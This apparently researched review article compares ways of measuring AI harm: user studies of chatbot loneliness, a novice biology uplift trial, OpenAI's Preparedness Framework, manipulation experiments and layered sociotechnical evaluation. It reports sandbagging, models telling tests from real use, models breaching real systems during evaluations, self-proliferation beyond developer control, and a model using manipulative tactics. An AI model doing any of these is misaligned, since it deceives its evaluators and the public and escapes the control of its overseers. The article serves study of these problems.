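# Measuring the harms of AI in use: user studies, field experiments, usage data and sociotechnical evaluation compared with dangerous-capability tests

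## Two kinds of question about AI harm

General-purpose AI systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then carry out many tasks, from drafting a letter to writing software. Almost a billion people use them for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Attempts to measure the harm these systems do, or might do, are of two kinds.

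One kind of question about AI harm is what a model could do in hostile hands. Researchers study this mainly through dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as culturing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. The other kind is what happens to people and society once a system is in everyday use. Here, someone can end up worse off even though nobody intended harm, as when a user wants company or help with an essay and a developer wants a popular product. Harm of use is damage of this sort, whether to the user or a third party, while misuse is damage that a user sets out to do.

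The standard question about misuse is whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule this out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal lab experience eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the web and the leading chatbots of the time, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the web alone. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the web group (6.6%) finished the core steps.

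The chatbots did not detectably help novices on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. But the trial had only nine successes in all, too few to settle the question, and the chatbot group tended to get further through the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that a chatbot multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

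One question about harm in use is whether people who talk to an AI assistant every day become lonelier. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Some typed, others spoke to a neutral or a more expressive voice, and the topics varied. Average loneliness fell slightly. But everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate its effect from that of the season or the holidays. People who spent longer with it each day ended the month lonelier, though this is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem.

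### Where the questions part

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts AI harms partly by who is at fault. In misuse, the user is an adversary who instructs the system to do damage against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system itself acts against its developer's intentions. Mistakes come from the complexity of the real world. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. The case of the lonely user falls somewhere between a mistake and a structural risk. There is no adversary, and the remedy might lie in the design, the business model or the user's own habits.

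Published lists of AI risks include about as many intentional risks as unintentional ones. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classed 35% of those they could code as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with the rest unclear. These shares reflect what experts write down, not how often each kind of harm occurs. Attention can be less even. Participants in a Columbia University meeting on open AI models wrote in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) that debate about openness focuses on malicious builders and users and often overlooks well-meaning developers and ill-judged deployments.

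The harms also differ in how they are distributed. A weapon made with a chatbot's help would be one event, perhaps the only one of its kind, and a single convincing laboratory demonstration is enough to raise the alarm. Loneliness comes in small amounts spread over many people, so researchers need to measure how often it occurs and how much, and showing only that it can happen is of little use. Some harms don't fit this division. Chatbot-assisted fraud is misuse but causes many separate losses, while a psychotic episode during ordinary use is rare and can be grave.

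The two kinds of question also differ in when they can be answered. Developers can test for weapons knowledge before anyone outside the company has access to the model, although Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. The effects of a month of companionship are harder to test in advance, and a laboratory can't reproduce a job market. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) make this point in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, which proposes a three-layer framework of capability, human interaction and systemic impact. An inaccurate model may mislead people, but whether it does depends on who uses it and for what, and some risks become visible only after widespread adoption.

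Which harms get measured also depends on who has a reason to look for them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks on AI systems), but for 2% of incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In two of the incidents, both from November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent, had warned investors about the type of risk behind the Gemini incident, but did not disclose the type that affected the Turkish outlets, either before or after. Securities law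 requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, so the gap doesn't prove that they ignore such harms internally, but it does mean that we shouldn't expect these filings to provide measurements of them.

### Terms for reading the evidence

Harm is easily confused with the risk of harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows safety engineers in defining a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and risk by how probable and severe that harm would be. A model that can explain how to culture a dangerous virus is a hazard. The risk depends on how many people would try to culture the virus and how far they would get, and harm occurs only once someone falls ill.

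Prevalence is the share of users or conversations that show some feature in a given period. Bengio and colleagues cite platform data from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which about 0.07% of weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. This figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused any of these crises, because some of its users would have one in any given week even without a chatbot.

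An effect size measures how much difference something makes. Researchers often give it in standard deviations (SD) so that they can compare results from different scales. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. At the start of Fang and colleagues' study, the average loneliness score was 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, with an SD of 0.77. A product that raised loneliness by 0.1 SD would move that average to about 2.30. By the conventional labels, set out in *Sculpting the developing brain*, a review of exercise research, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. When samples are huge, size deserves more attention than statistical significance because, as *Meaningful Associations Redux* points out, nearly every effect in a large dataset differs from zero to some degree.

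Randomisation means assigning treatments by chance. In a large enough study, this spreads lonely, busy and newly divorced people about evenly across the groups. A later difference between groups then comes from either the treatment or luck, and statisticians can calculate how likely luck alone is to produce a difference that large. Fang and colleagues randomised which version of the chatbot people used, but people chose how many minutes to spend on it. Someone whose marriage breaks up in the second week may both talk to the chatbot more and feel lonelier. This is confounding, in which a third factor drives both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps account for lonely people who arrive as heavy users, but not for events during the study, such as a breakup.

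A proxy measure stands in for something that is hard to observe directly. Scores on sets of biology questions are a proxy for how much a model would help someone doing laboratory work, but they can predict this help poorly. The leading models were already outperforming experts on such tests when the novices studied by Hong and colleagues gained little from using them.

Last, a sound result may not apply to other people and settings. Hong and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates, and developers have since replaced the models they used, so the result may not hold for a determined group with years to work and a newer model. Fang and colleagues' participants were 40 years old on average and used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, so the study offers little evidence about a teenager who spends every evening on a companion app.

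### Rare harms and small shifts

Suppose an assistant has a billion weekly users and does serious harm to 1 in 10,000 of them each week, or 100,000 people. If a research team follows 1,000 users for a week, the expected number of cases is 0.1. The chance that none of them is seriously harmed is 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905, so the team would find no cases about nine times in ten.

Drug-safety researchers often face this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for such cases: if no case turns up among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,000 people that is 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the real rate in the example and would mean three million people harmed each week among a billion users. If the risk is the same every week, following the same 1,000 people for four weeks raises the expected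 number of cases only to 0.4, which still leaves a two-in-three chance of seeing no one harmed.

The team would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case in a week, and a single case wouldn't be evidence that the assistant caused it. If the same harm happens to 1 in 10,000 people a week without the assistant, and the assistant doubles that rate, then by the standard formula a week-long randomised trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Almost no one except the operator of a large product can assemble groups that large.

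A small average shift, by contrast, can harm many people without being noticeable in any individual case. If a product raised every user's loneliness by 0.1 SD, each score on the eight-question scale that Fang and colleagues used would rise by 0.077 of a point, less than if the user had moved one answer by one step. No user would notice, and no journalist would have a case to describe. But suppose, for simplicity, that scores follow a bell curve and that anyone more than two SD above the original average needs help. The shift would raise the share of users who need help from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about six million more people among a billion users.

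Weiss (2011), in *Synthetic Food Colors and Neurobehavioral Hazards*, used the same reasoning in a real dispute. The US Food and Drug Administration had played down an effect of food colouring on children's behaviour because it was only 0.18 SD. Weiss replied with an example using IQ scores. If the average falls from 100 to 97, a shift of 0.2 SD, the share of children scoring below 70 rises from 2.3% to 3.6%. Among the 76 million children then in the United States, that meant 990,000 more below 70. The reasoning rests on an idea from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, which *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* summarises. Why a particular person fell ill and why one population has more illness than another are different questions, and they may have different answers. Interviews with people whom a chatbot has harmed, however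 careful, address only why those individuals were harmed.

The arithmetic assumes that everyone changes by the same amount and that the change lasts. An average of 0.1 SD could equally be a full SD in a tenth of users and nothing in the rest, which would call for a quite different response. Small effects also don't necessarily accumulate. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, a reply in a debate among psychologists, argues that claims of accumulation need evidence, or at least a falsifiable line of reasoning, since people may also get used to what affects them.

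### What a developer tunes on

Companies usually guide changes to a product with data they can collect by the million, such as thumbs-up ratings, clicks, minutes spent and whether a user comes back the next day, rather than with users' loneliness scores. Each of these is a proxy for how well the product served the user, and often a fair one. But a developer who repeatedly adjusts the product to raise a proxy keeps every change that raises it, including changes that don't help anyone, so the proxy can become a less accurate measure of how well the product serves users.

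Suppose a user asks an AI model for an opinion on her plan to put her savings into a café. A warm endorsement is more likely to get a thumbs-up that afternoon than a list of flaws. If the café fails eighteen months later, the ratings won't reflect that. Over millions of conversations, tuning the model on ratings would favour endorsements, and satisfaction, return visits and time spent could all rise.

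Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose systems are often sycophantic, meaning that their answers match a user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 for this reason. But flattery in the output doesn't prove that tuning on ratings caused it, or that it harmed users. The claim that a product can harm people while every measured metric improves is a hypothesis. Testing it requires an outcome the developer did not tune for, such as loneliness or the accuracy of users' beliefs, and a comparison in which the metric rises while that outcome gets worse.

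In Fang and colleagues' experiment, people used the expressive voice longest, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet for the same amount of use, those who used the voice ended the month slightly less lonely than those who typed, but this advantage shrank as daily use grew.

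## Dangerous-capability evaluations and what they leave out

Until 2023, researchers mostly tested language models for faults such as racial bias, toxic language and false statements. In May of that year, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes proposed adding tests for much larger dangers. Their paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), is about harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of social and political life. It recommends that developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could cause such harm, and separately test whether it has any tendency to do so.

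Their rule of thumb was that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. This assumption makes testing practical because nobody has to estimate how many attackers there would be or how hard they would try. But it also means that a test result identifies a hazard without forecasting harm, which also depends on the setting, the users' intentions and any filters on the output, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *FUSE*.

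Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, persuasion and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its developer's control and keep itself running elsewhere). They deliberately left out structural risks, the method's largest omission, because these depend heavily on the society around a model, and testing the model reveals less about them.

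Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), covers an early round of such tests. In capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer to find hidden text, the strongest models solved entry-level problems but struggled when they had to explore and plan at length. Google also tested whether the models could persuade or deceive people in one-to-one conversation. According to Jin and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues put the 2023 proposal into practice in 2024 with tests of cyber skills, self-proliferation and self-reasoning.

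### From threat model to safeguard

The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The danger must also be measurable and go beyond what people could do with older tools, such as those of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

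Evaluators next look for where the person in the threat model would get stuck. For biological weapons, OpenAI's main concern is a novice with some basic technical training. OpenAI divides the making of a weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release, and tests whether a model can supply critical information at each stage, including advice when laboratory work goes wrong. A model adds little if it can only repeat what the novice could read in a textbook.

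Evaluators can't ask test subjects to build a weapon, so they need a stand-in task, such as exam questions, a capture-the-flag exercise or a harmless laboratory procedure. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn that success at a stand-in task doesn't always predict success at the real one. They propose measuring how similar tasks are and trusting a stand-in only after it has predicted performance on closely related tasks, for instance by accounting for more than a quarter of the variation in new data. That threshold is modest, and predicting whether someone could build a weapon would still require extrapolating from safe tasks.

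The evaluators then try to get the model's best performance, as an attacker would. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using its most powerful settings and the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI can't overcome sandbagging, it plans to assume a cautiously high score.

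The next step is to compare the result with a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that might plausibly reach one, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest it has. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the results, which inform its decision but don't determine it. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an outside assessment. The 2025 framework has two levels, defined as follows for weapons and cyberattacks.

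| Level | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable vulnerabilities | Safeguards before release, and tighter security during development |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full work of making a threat without human intervention | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |

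Safeguards against malicious users include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, and limiting access to users the company trusts. OpenAI must describe how each safeguard would block the route to harm and how well it works. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor.

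The cyber threshold has been used the most. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning for each new model as though it could reach High. By August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was at Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release. OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and continued testing before deciding whether to classify Astra as Critical.

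OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework that August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model leaves sealed research environments for staff use, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds.

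Other developers make similar promises in different terms. Anthropic promises to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google promises to track help with "high impact cyber attacks". But the companies set different tasks, grade them differently and report different information, and Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that nobody can compare the results meaningfully.

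### What novices achieved in a laboratory

An exam score describes the model alone, but most threat models about novices depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model didn't help. Their review of uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta found inadequate samples and missing control groups.

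Hong and colleagues included a control group and had 153 novice participants, the largest sample of any such laboratory trial when they published in February 2026. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They all had four hours of chatbot training before the researchers randomly assigned them to a group with chatbots or a web-only group. The researchers then gave them objectives but no instructions, and a stock list that included items they didn't need. Both groups could search the web and watch videos but could not ask another person for help, and firewalls blocked the web-only group from using chatbots. The staff who judged the work did not know which group it came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and one other organisation funded the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory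 board but no authority over the design.

The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 40.4% of the chatbot group (about 31 people) and 18.8% of the web group (about 14) would finish the core sequence. In a companion survey, subject experts and practised forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Because the work was much harder than expected, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was no difference.

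It is better evidence against a very large effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The estimate of about 1.4 for a typical task came from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after seeing the results. For the core sequence, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect, and the intervals around all three estimates exclude it. They also rule out that chatbots of mid-2025 turned novices like these into competent virologists. A smaller effect, such as a doubling, remains possible, and its importance depends on how many people would try.

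Results on intermediate steps favoured the chatbot group more consistently. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of that group succeeded. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with a chatbot and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance), and the chatbot users succeeded about six days sooner. With more time, some of these people might have finished the whole sequence, or they might have got stuck at the later steps, as nearly everyone did.

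The models beat experts on written tests but helped novices little. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests overstate how useful the models are to novices, because specialists write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models were frequently wrong on one task that called for detailed analysis. The researchers also suggest that participants used the models poorly. Participants sent 23 prompts a day on average, but 40% never uploaded an image for the chatbot to examine. However, heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

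If novices can't judge a chatbot's answers, high test scores overstate what they could do with its help. If they only needed practice with chatbots, the trial understates what they could do, and the danger will grow as people get used to using them. The trial can't show which explanation is right. It also didn't include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Newer models and specialised tools could make an attempt easier.

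Human trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. To keep pace with new releases, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula that would estimate uplift from a model's test scores, with new trials run only as spot checks or when the estimate looked alarming. Fitting the formula would require good trials that show how scores translate into human performance, and there are still very few of them.

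### Manipulation as the border case

This method suits manipulation less well. Manipulation can be an attack, as when a propagandist uses a chatbot to influence voters, but it succeeds only if somebody changes their mind, so evaluators can't measure its effect by testing the model alone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts, and distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which gives people evidence and leaves them to weigh it.

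Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. They first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive or make things up in the other half.

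Afterwards participants recorded their views again and could act on them by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, or putting part of a bonus of a few pounds or dollars towards a cause or product. At the end, they learned that the organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The researchers measured attempts to manipulate separately from their effects. To measure attempts, they used a language model to count replies that contained any of eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They did this only for the policy conversations, the one subject on which they had checked the automated count against human ratings. When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one tactic. Without that instruction, 8.8% did, so having a goal to pursue was enough to make the model manipulate to some extent.

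But giving more than three times as many manipulative replies did not detectably change the model's effect on people's policy views. Both versions of the model moved people more than the cards did on three of the four measures, and the researchers found no significant difference between the versions on any of them. Results on the other subjects were mixed. The openly manipulative version did better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their views about supplements. Without the manipulative instructions, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening views about supplements.

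Some tactics may even backfire. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. The model may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, a developer who measured harm by counting manipulative replies could badly overestimate or underestimate it.

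The experiment can't show how much of the effect was manipulation, because the outcome measures also count people whom the model convinced with sound arguments, and a conversation may hold attention better than a set of cards whatever its content. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, sometimes being less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to spend money on them. Because it would be unethical to do people real harm, the stakes were small and each person had one short session. Akbulut and colleagues chose such low-level outcomes partly because slight harm to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, but an experiment on individuals can't test whether it does.

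### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Google DeepMind published its first results from these experiments in the safety framework report it released with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025. The first version of that framework tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

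OpenAI gave two reasons in the new framework. It believes that many AI persuasion problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it found that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the other measures the company said it would use to deal with the risk: written rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. The company also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.

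Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be shifting from treating persuasion as a core risk to treating it as a matter for society, regulators or its existing policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He cited the old framework's Critical level, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model would be dangerous however society responded.

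OpenAI's reasoning is consistent, but it depends on how extreme harm is defined. Shevlane and colleagues counted "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse" as a possible extreme harm, and by that definition persuasion plainly belongs among the tracked risks. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and it would be hard to trace thousands of deaths to a persuasive chatbot. Nuclear risks also lost their tracked status in 2025, but OpenAI kept them on the framework's list of areas for further research, which doesn't include persuasion.

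Rules for campaigns and investigations of misuse apply to people who are already using the product, whereas tracked categories apply before release. OpenAI can't release a model that crosses a category's threshold until the safeguards are in place. If OpenAI found that a new model was far more persuasive than any before it, the company could still decide to delay it, but its framework would no longer require it to.

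### What the method catches and what it misses

That obligation is one of the method's main strengths, because a developer commits in advance to changing its plans if a test gives a certain result, and outsiders can check whether it does. The tests can also give early warning, as they did for cyber skills when results rose from 27% to 76% in three months. Developers can rerun automated tests on each new model under the same conditions, which is not possible with a study in which 153 people do laboratory work over a summer.

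Pressure to pass can make a test less reliable, though. Shevlane and colleagues warned that if developers train their models on the evaluations, even by accident, good results will no longer show that a model is safe. They also warned that testing could itself do harm, which has happened. Free Press Journal reports that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic then found its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI has since stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training.

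The method mostly misses the harms that its entry criteria exclude. Suppose that everyday use of a chatbot made people slightly lonelier. OpenAI could describe and measure how this happens, which would meet two of its five criteria. But it would be hard to attribute thousands of deaths or grave injuries to the product, people were lonely long before chatbots, and the harm would build up over months in which the company could still change the design. Loneliness would therefore fail the other three criteria, however many people it affected. It also involves no attacker, so a threat model would contain no step at which evaluators could ask whether the model helps.

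Dangerous-capability tests would miss some of these harms even with different criteria. A test that consists of single questions or one session can't detect harms that develop over weeks of conversation, a limitation that Vaccaro and colleagues also note. The tests also can't measure how often a harm occurs in public use. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its policy replies when the researchers told it to, but the rate in public use depends on how many businesses and individuals give their chatbots such instructions, which this kind of experiment can't measure.

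Defenders of dangerous-capability tests reply that developers should not wait to see how often the worst harms occur. OpenAI acknowledges that records of past use are informative about existing risks, but says that a new kind of catastrophe has no record and that a company may need strong safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". If a released model helped somebody start an epidemic, the first recorded case would already be a disaster. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm in these tests, whereas in most behavioural research a false alarm is the more serious mistake. They therefore want larger trials and more lenient statistical standards for raising concern.

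This is a good argument for testing before release, even with crude tests, but it does not extend to harms that are slow and reversible. A developer can wait to learn about those from people using the product, as long as somebody is looking for them. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluation to continue after release even for extreme risks. They asked developers to monitor their models in use and build new tests around what they saw, because users find applications that no tester thought of.

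## Layered frameworks for evaluating AI in its social setting

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sets out the full version of the three-layer framework that Weidinger and Isaac summarised. The framework can help evaluators decide where to look for slow harms in ordinary use. At the capability layer, they test the AI system and its technical parts, such as its training data, outputs and safety filters. At the human-interaction layer, they study whether the system works for the people who use it, which groups it serves badly, and what side effects it has. At the systemic-impact layer, they look at the institutions, markets, public knowledge and natural environment around it. Each layer adds more of the circumstances that determine whether a capability causes harm.

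The framework also covers misuse. For dangerous biological information, a capability evaluation tests whether a system can produce it, and a human-interaction evaluation measures how hard it is for people to use it for harm. Under this framework, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was a human-interaction study, whereas most dangerous-capability tests examine only the model.

Weidinger and colleagues base the framework on system safety, an engineering approach they take from Nancy Leveson. Older safety methods came from industries that handled hazardous materials under fixed procedures. Engineers worked out how each part or step could fail and treated the sum of these assessments as an assessment of the whole. This works poorly when people and software can interact in many different ways, because danger can then arise from the interaction. System safety therefore treats safety as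 a property of the whole system, including its users.

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) invent an example in which a worker tells her company's mental-health chatbot she feels overwhelmed. A database supplies her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. A moment of stress becomes a high-priority case with a formal report on file. The language model responded sensibly to the input it received, so a test of the model alone could easily miss the problem.

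### Misinformation at all three layers

Weidinger and colleagues work through one harm, misinformation, from the model to society. At the capability layer, an evaluator can measure how often a system gives false answers. The benchmark TruthfulQA does this for falsehoods that a model may have picked up by imitating human writing. Other evaluators measure the share of a system's statements that they can trace to an identified source, but not the quality of those sources. Neither figure shows whether anyone would be misled, since hardly anyone would believe some false content, such as a video of a cat scuba diving.

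At the human-interaction layer, evaluators can measure how well people tell false content from true, or how much their beliefs change after they see the content. They also need to check whether people stop believing things that are true. Earlier research found that labeling some items as fake can backfire by making people trust the unlabeled ones more.

The two layers can rank products differently. Suppose one assistant answers 10% of questions falsely, and because its users know it makes mistakes, they believe only 10% of the false answers. Another answers 2% falsely, but its users trust it and believe 90% of the false answers. The second assistant is more accurate, yet it leaves users with a false belief after 1.8% of questions, compared with 1% for the first.

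At the systemic-impact layer, evaluators measure effects across a population. They can track public trust in the media as AI use grows, or estimate how much of what people read and watch is false synthetic content. Researchers made a similar estimate for fake news in 2020, using nationally representative samples of what Americans saw on phones, computers and television. Some effects exist only at this level. For example, if millions of people write with the same model, their ideas may grow more alike, but a study of any one person would not detect this.

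Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluators can work at all three layers at once and need not leave everything except capability tests until after release. Early in a project, they can inspect training data, run psychology experiments on why people believe false claims, and study the economic effects of a comparable older technology. One exercise can also serve two layers. When testers try to get harmful material out of a chatbot, they gain evidence about its capability from what they obtain and about human interaction from how hard it was to obtain.

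Nobody can measure a technology's actual effect on society early in its life. Evaluation at that stage can still change the technology's course but has little evidence to draw on, while later evaluation has better information but less influence. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma. Weidinger and colleagues think the dilemma is a little less severe for software, since developers can update it after release.

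Irene Solaiman and colleagues, whose work Weidinger and colleagues drew on, also published a framework in 2023. It separates what evaluators can test in a base system from what they can assess only in a social context. Energy use involves both. An evaluator can measure a model's electricity consumption in the laboratory, but the damage depends on the local power grid, the water supply near the data centre and the people who live there. The two-part division is simpler, but it groups loneliness among users with disruption of the labour market, and researchers would study those in quite different ways.

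### What evaluators were measuring in 2023

Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed existing evaluations. Weidinger and Isaac report that 85.6% were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human-interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic-impact layer.

To get these figures, the team and its reviewers listed every evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included an academic paper or online report if it reported results for a generative AI system and either contained a set of test inputs with a metric or applied a method such as a user study. The survey counted published evaluations without weighting them, so a benchmark that takes an afternoon to run would count the same as a year of fieldwork in a hospital.

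Some of the imbalance probably reflects these rules. ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, which left little time to study its effects on society, and research on older technologies such as social media did not qualify. Companies have also long tested products on users without publishing the results, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, so the survey would have missed much of their human-interaction work. But these omissions are unlikely to account for a ratio of sixteen to one.

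Most of the same team soon repeated the survey more systematically. For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and the technical documents of major models for English-language work published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. They found more than 200 evaluations and much the same pattern, though human-interaction and systemic studies were more common for some risks, including environmental damage and the loss of personal autonomy. Automated benchmarks were numerous partly because AI researchers are familiar with them and anyone can run one on a commercial model through its public interface. The second survey covers only two more months than the first, so both describe the field as it was in 2023.

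### Advice rated with and without the user's circumstances

The framework's central claim is that whether an output is harmful depends on context. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this claim. If it is true, the same advice should get a different safety score once the rater knows who asked for it.

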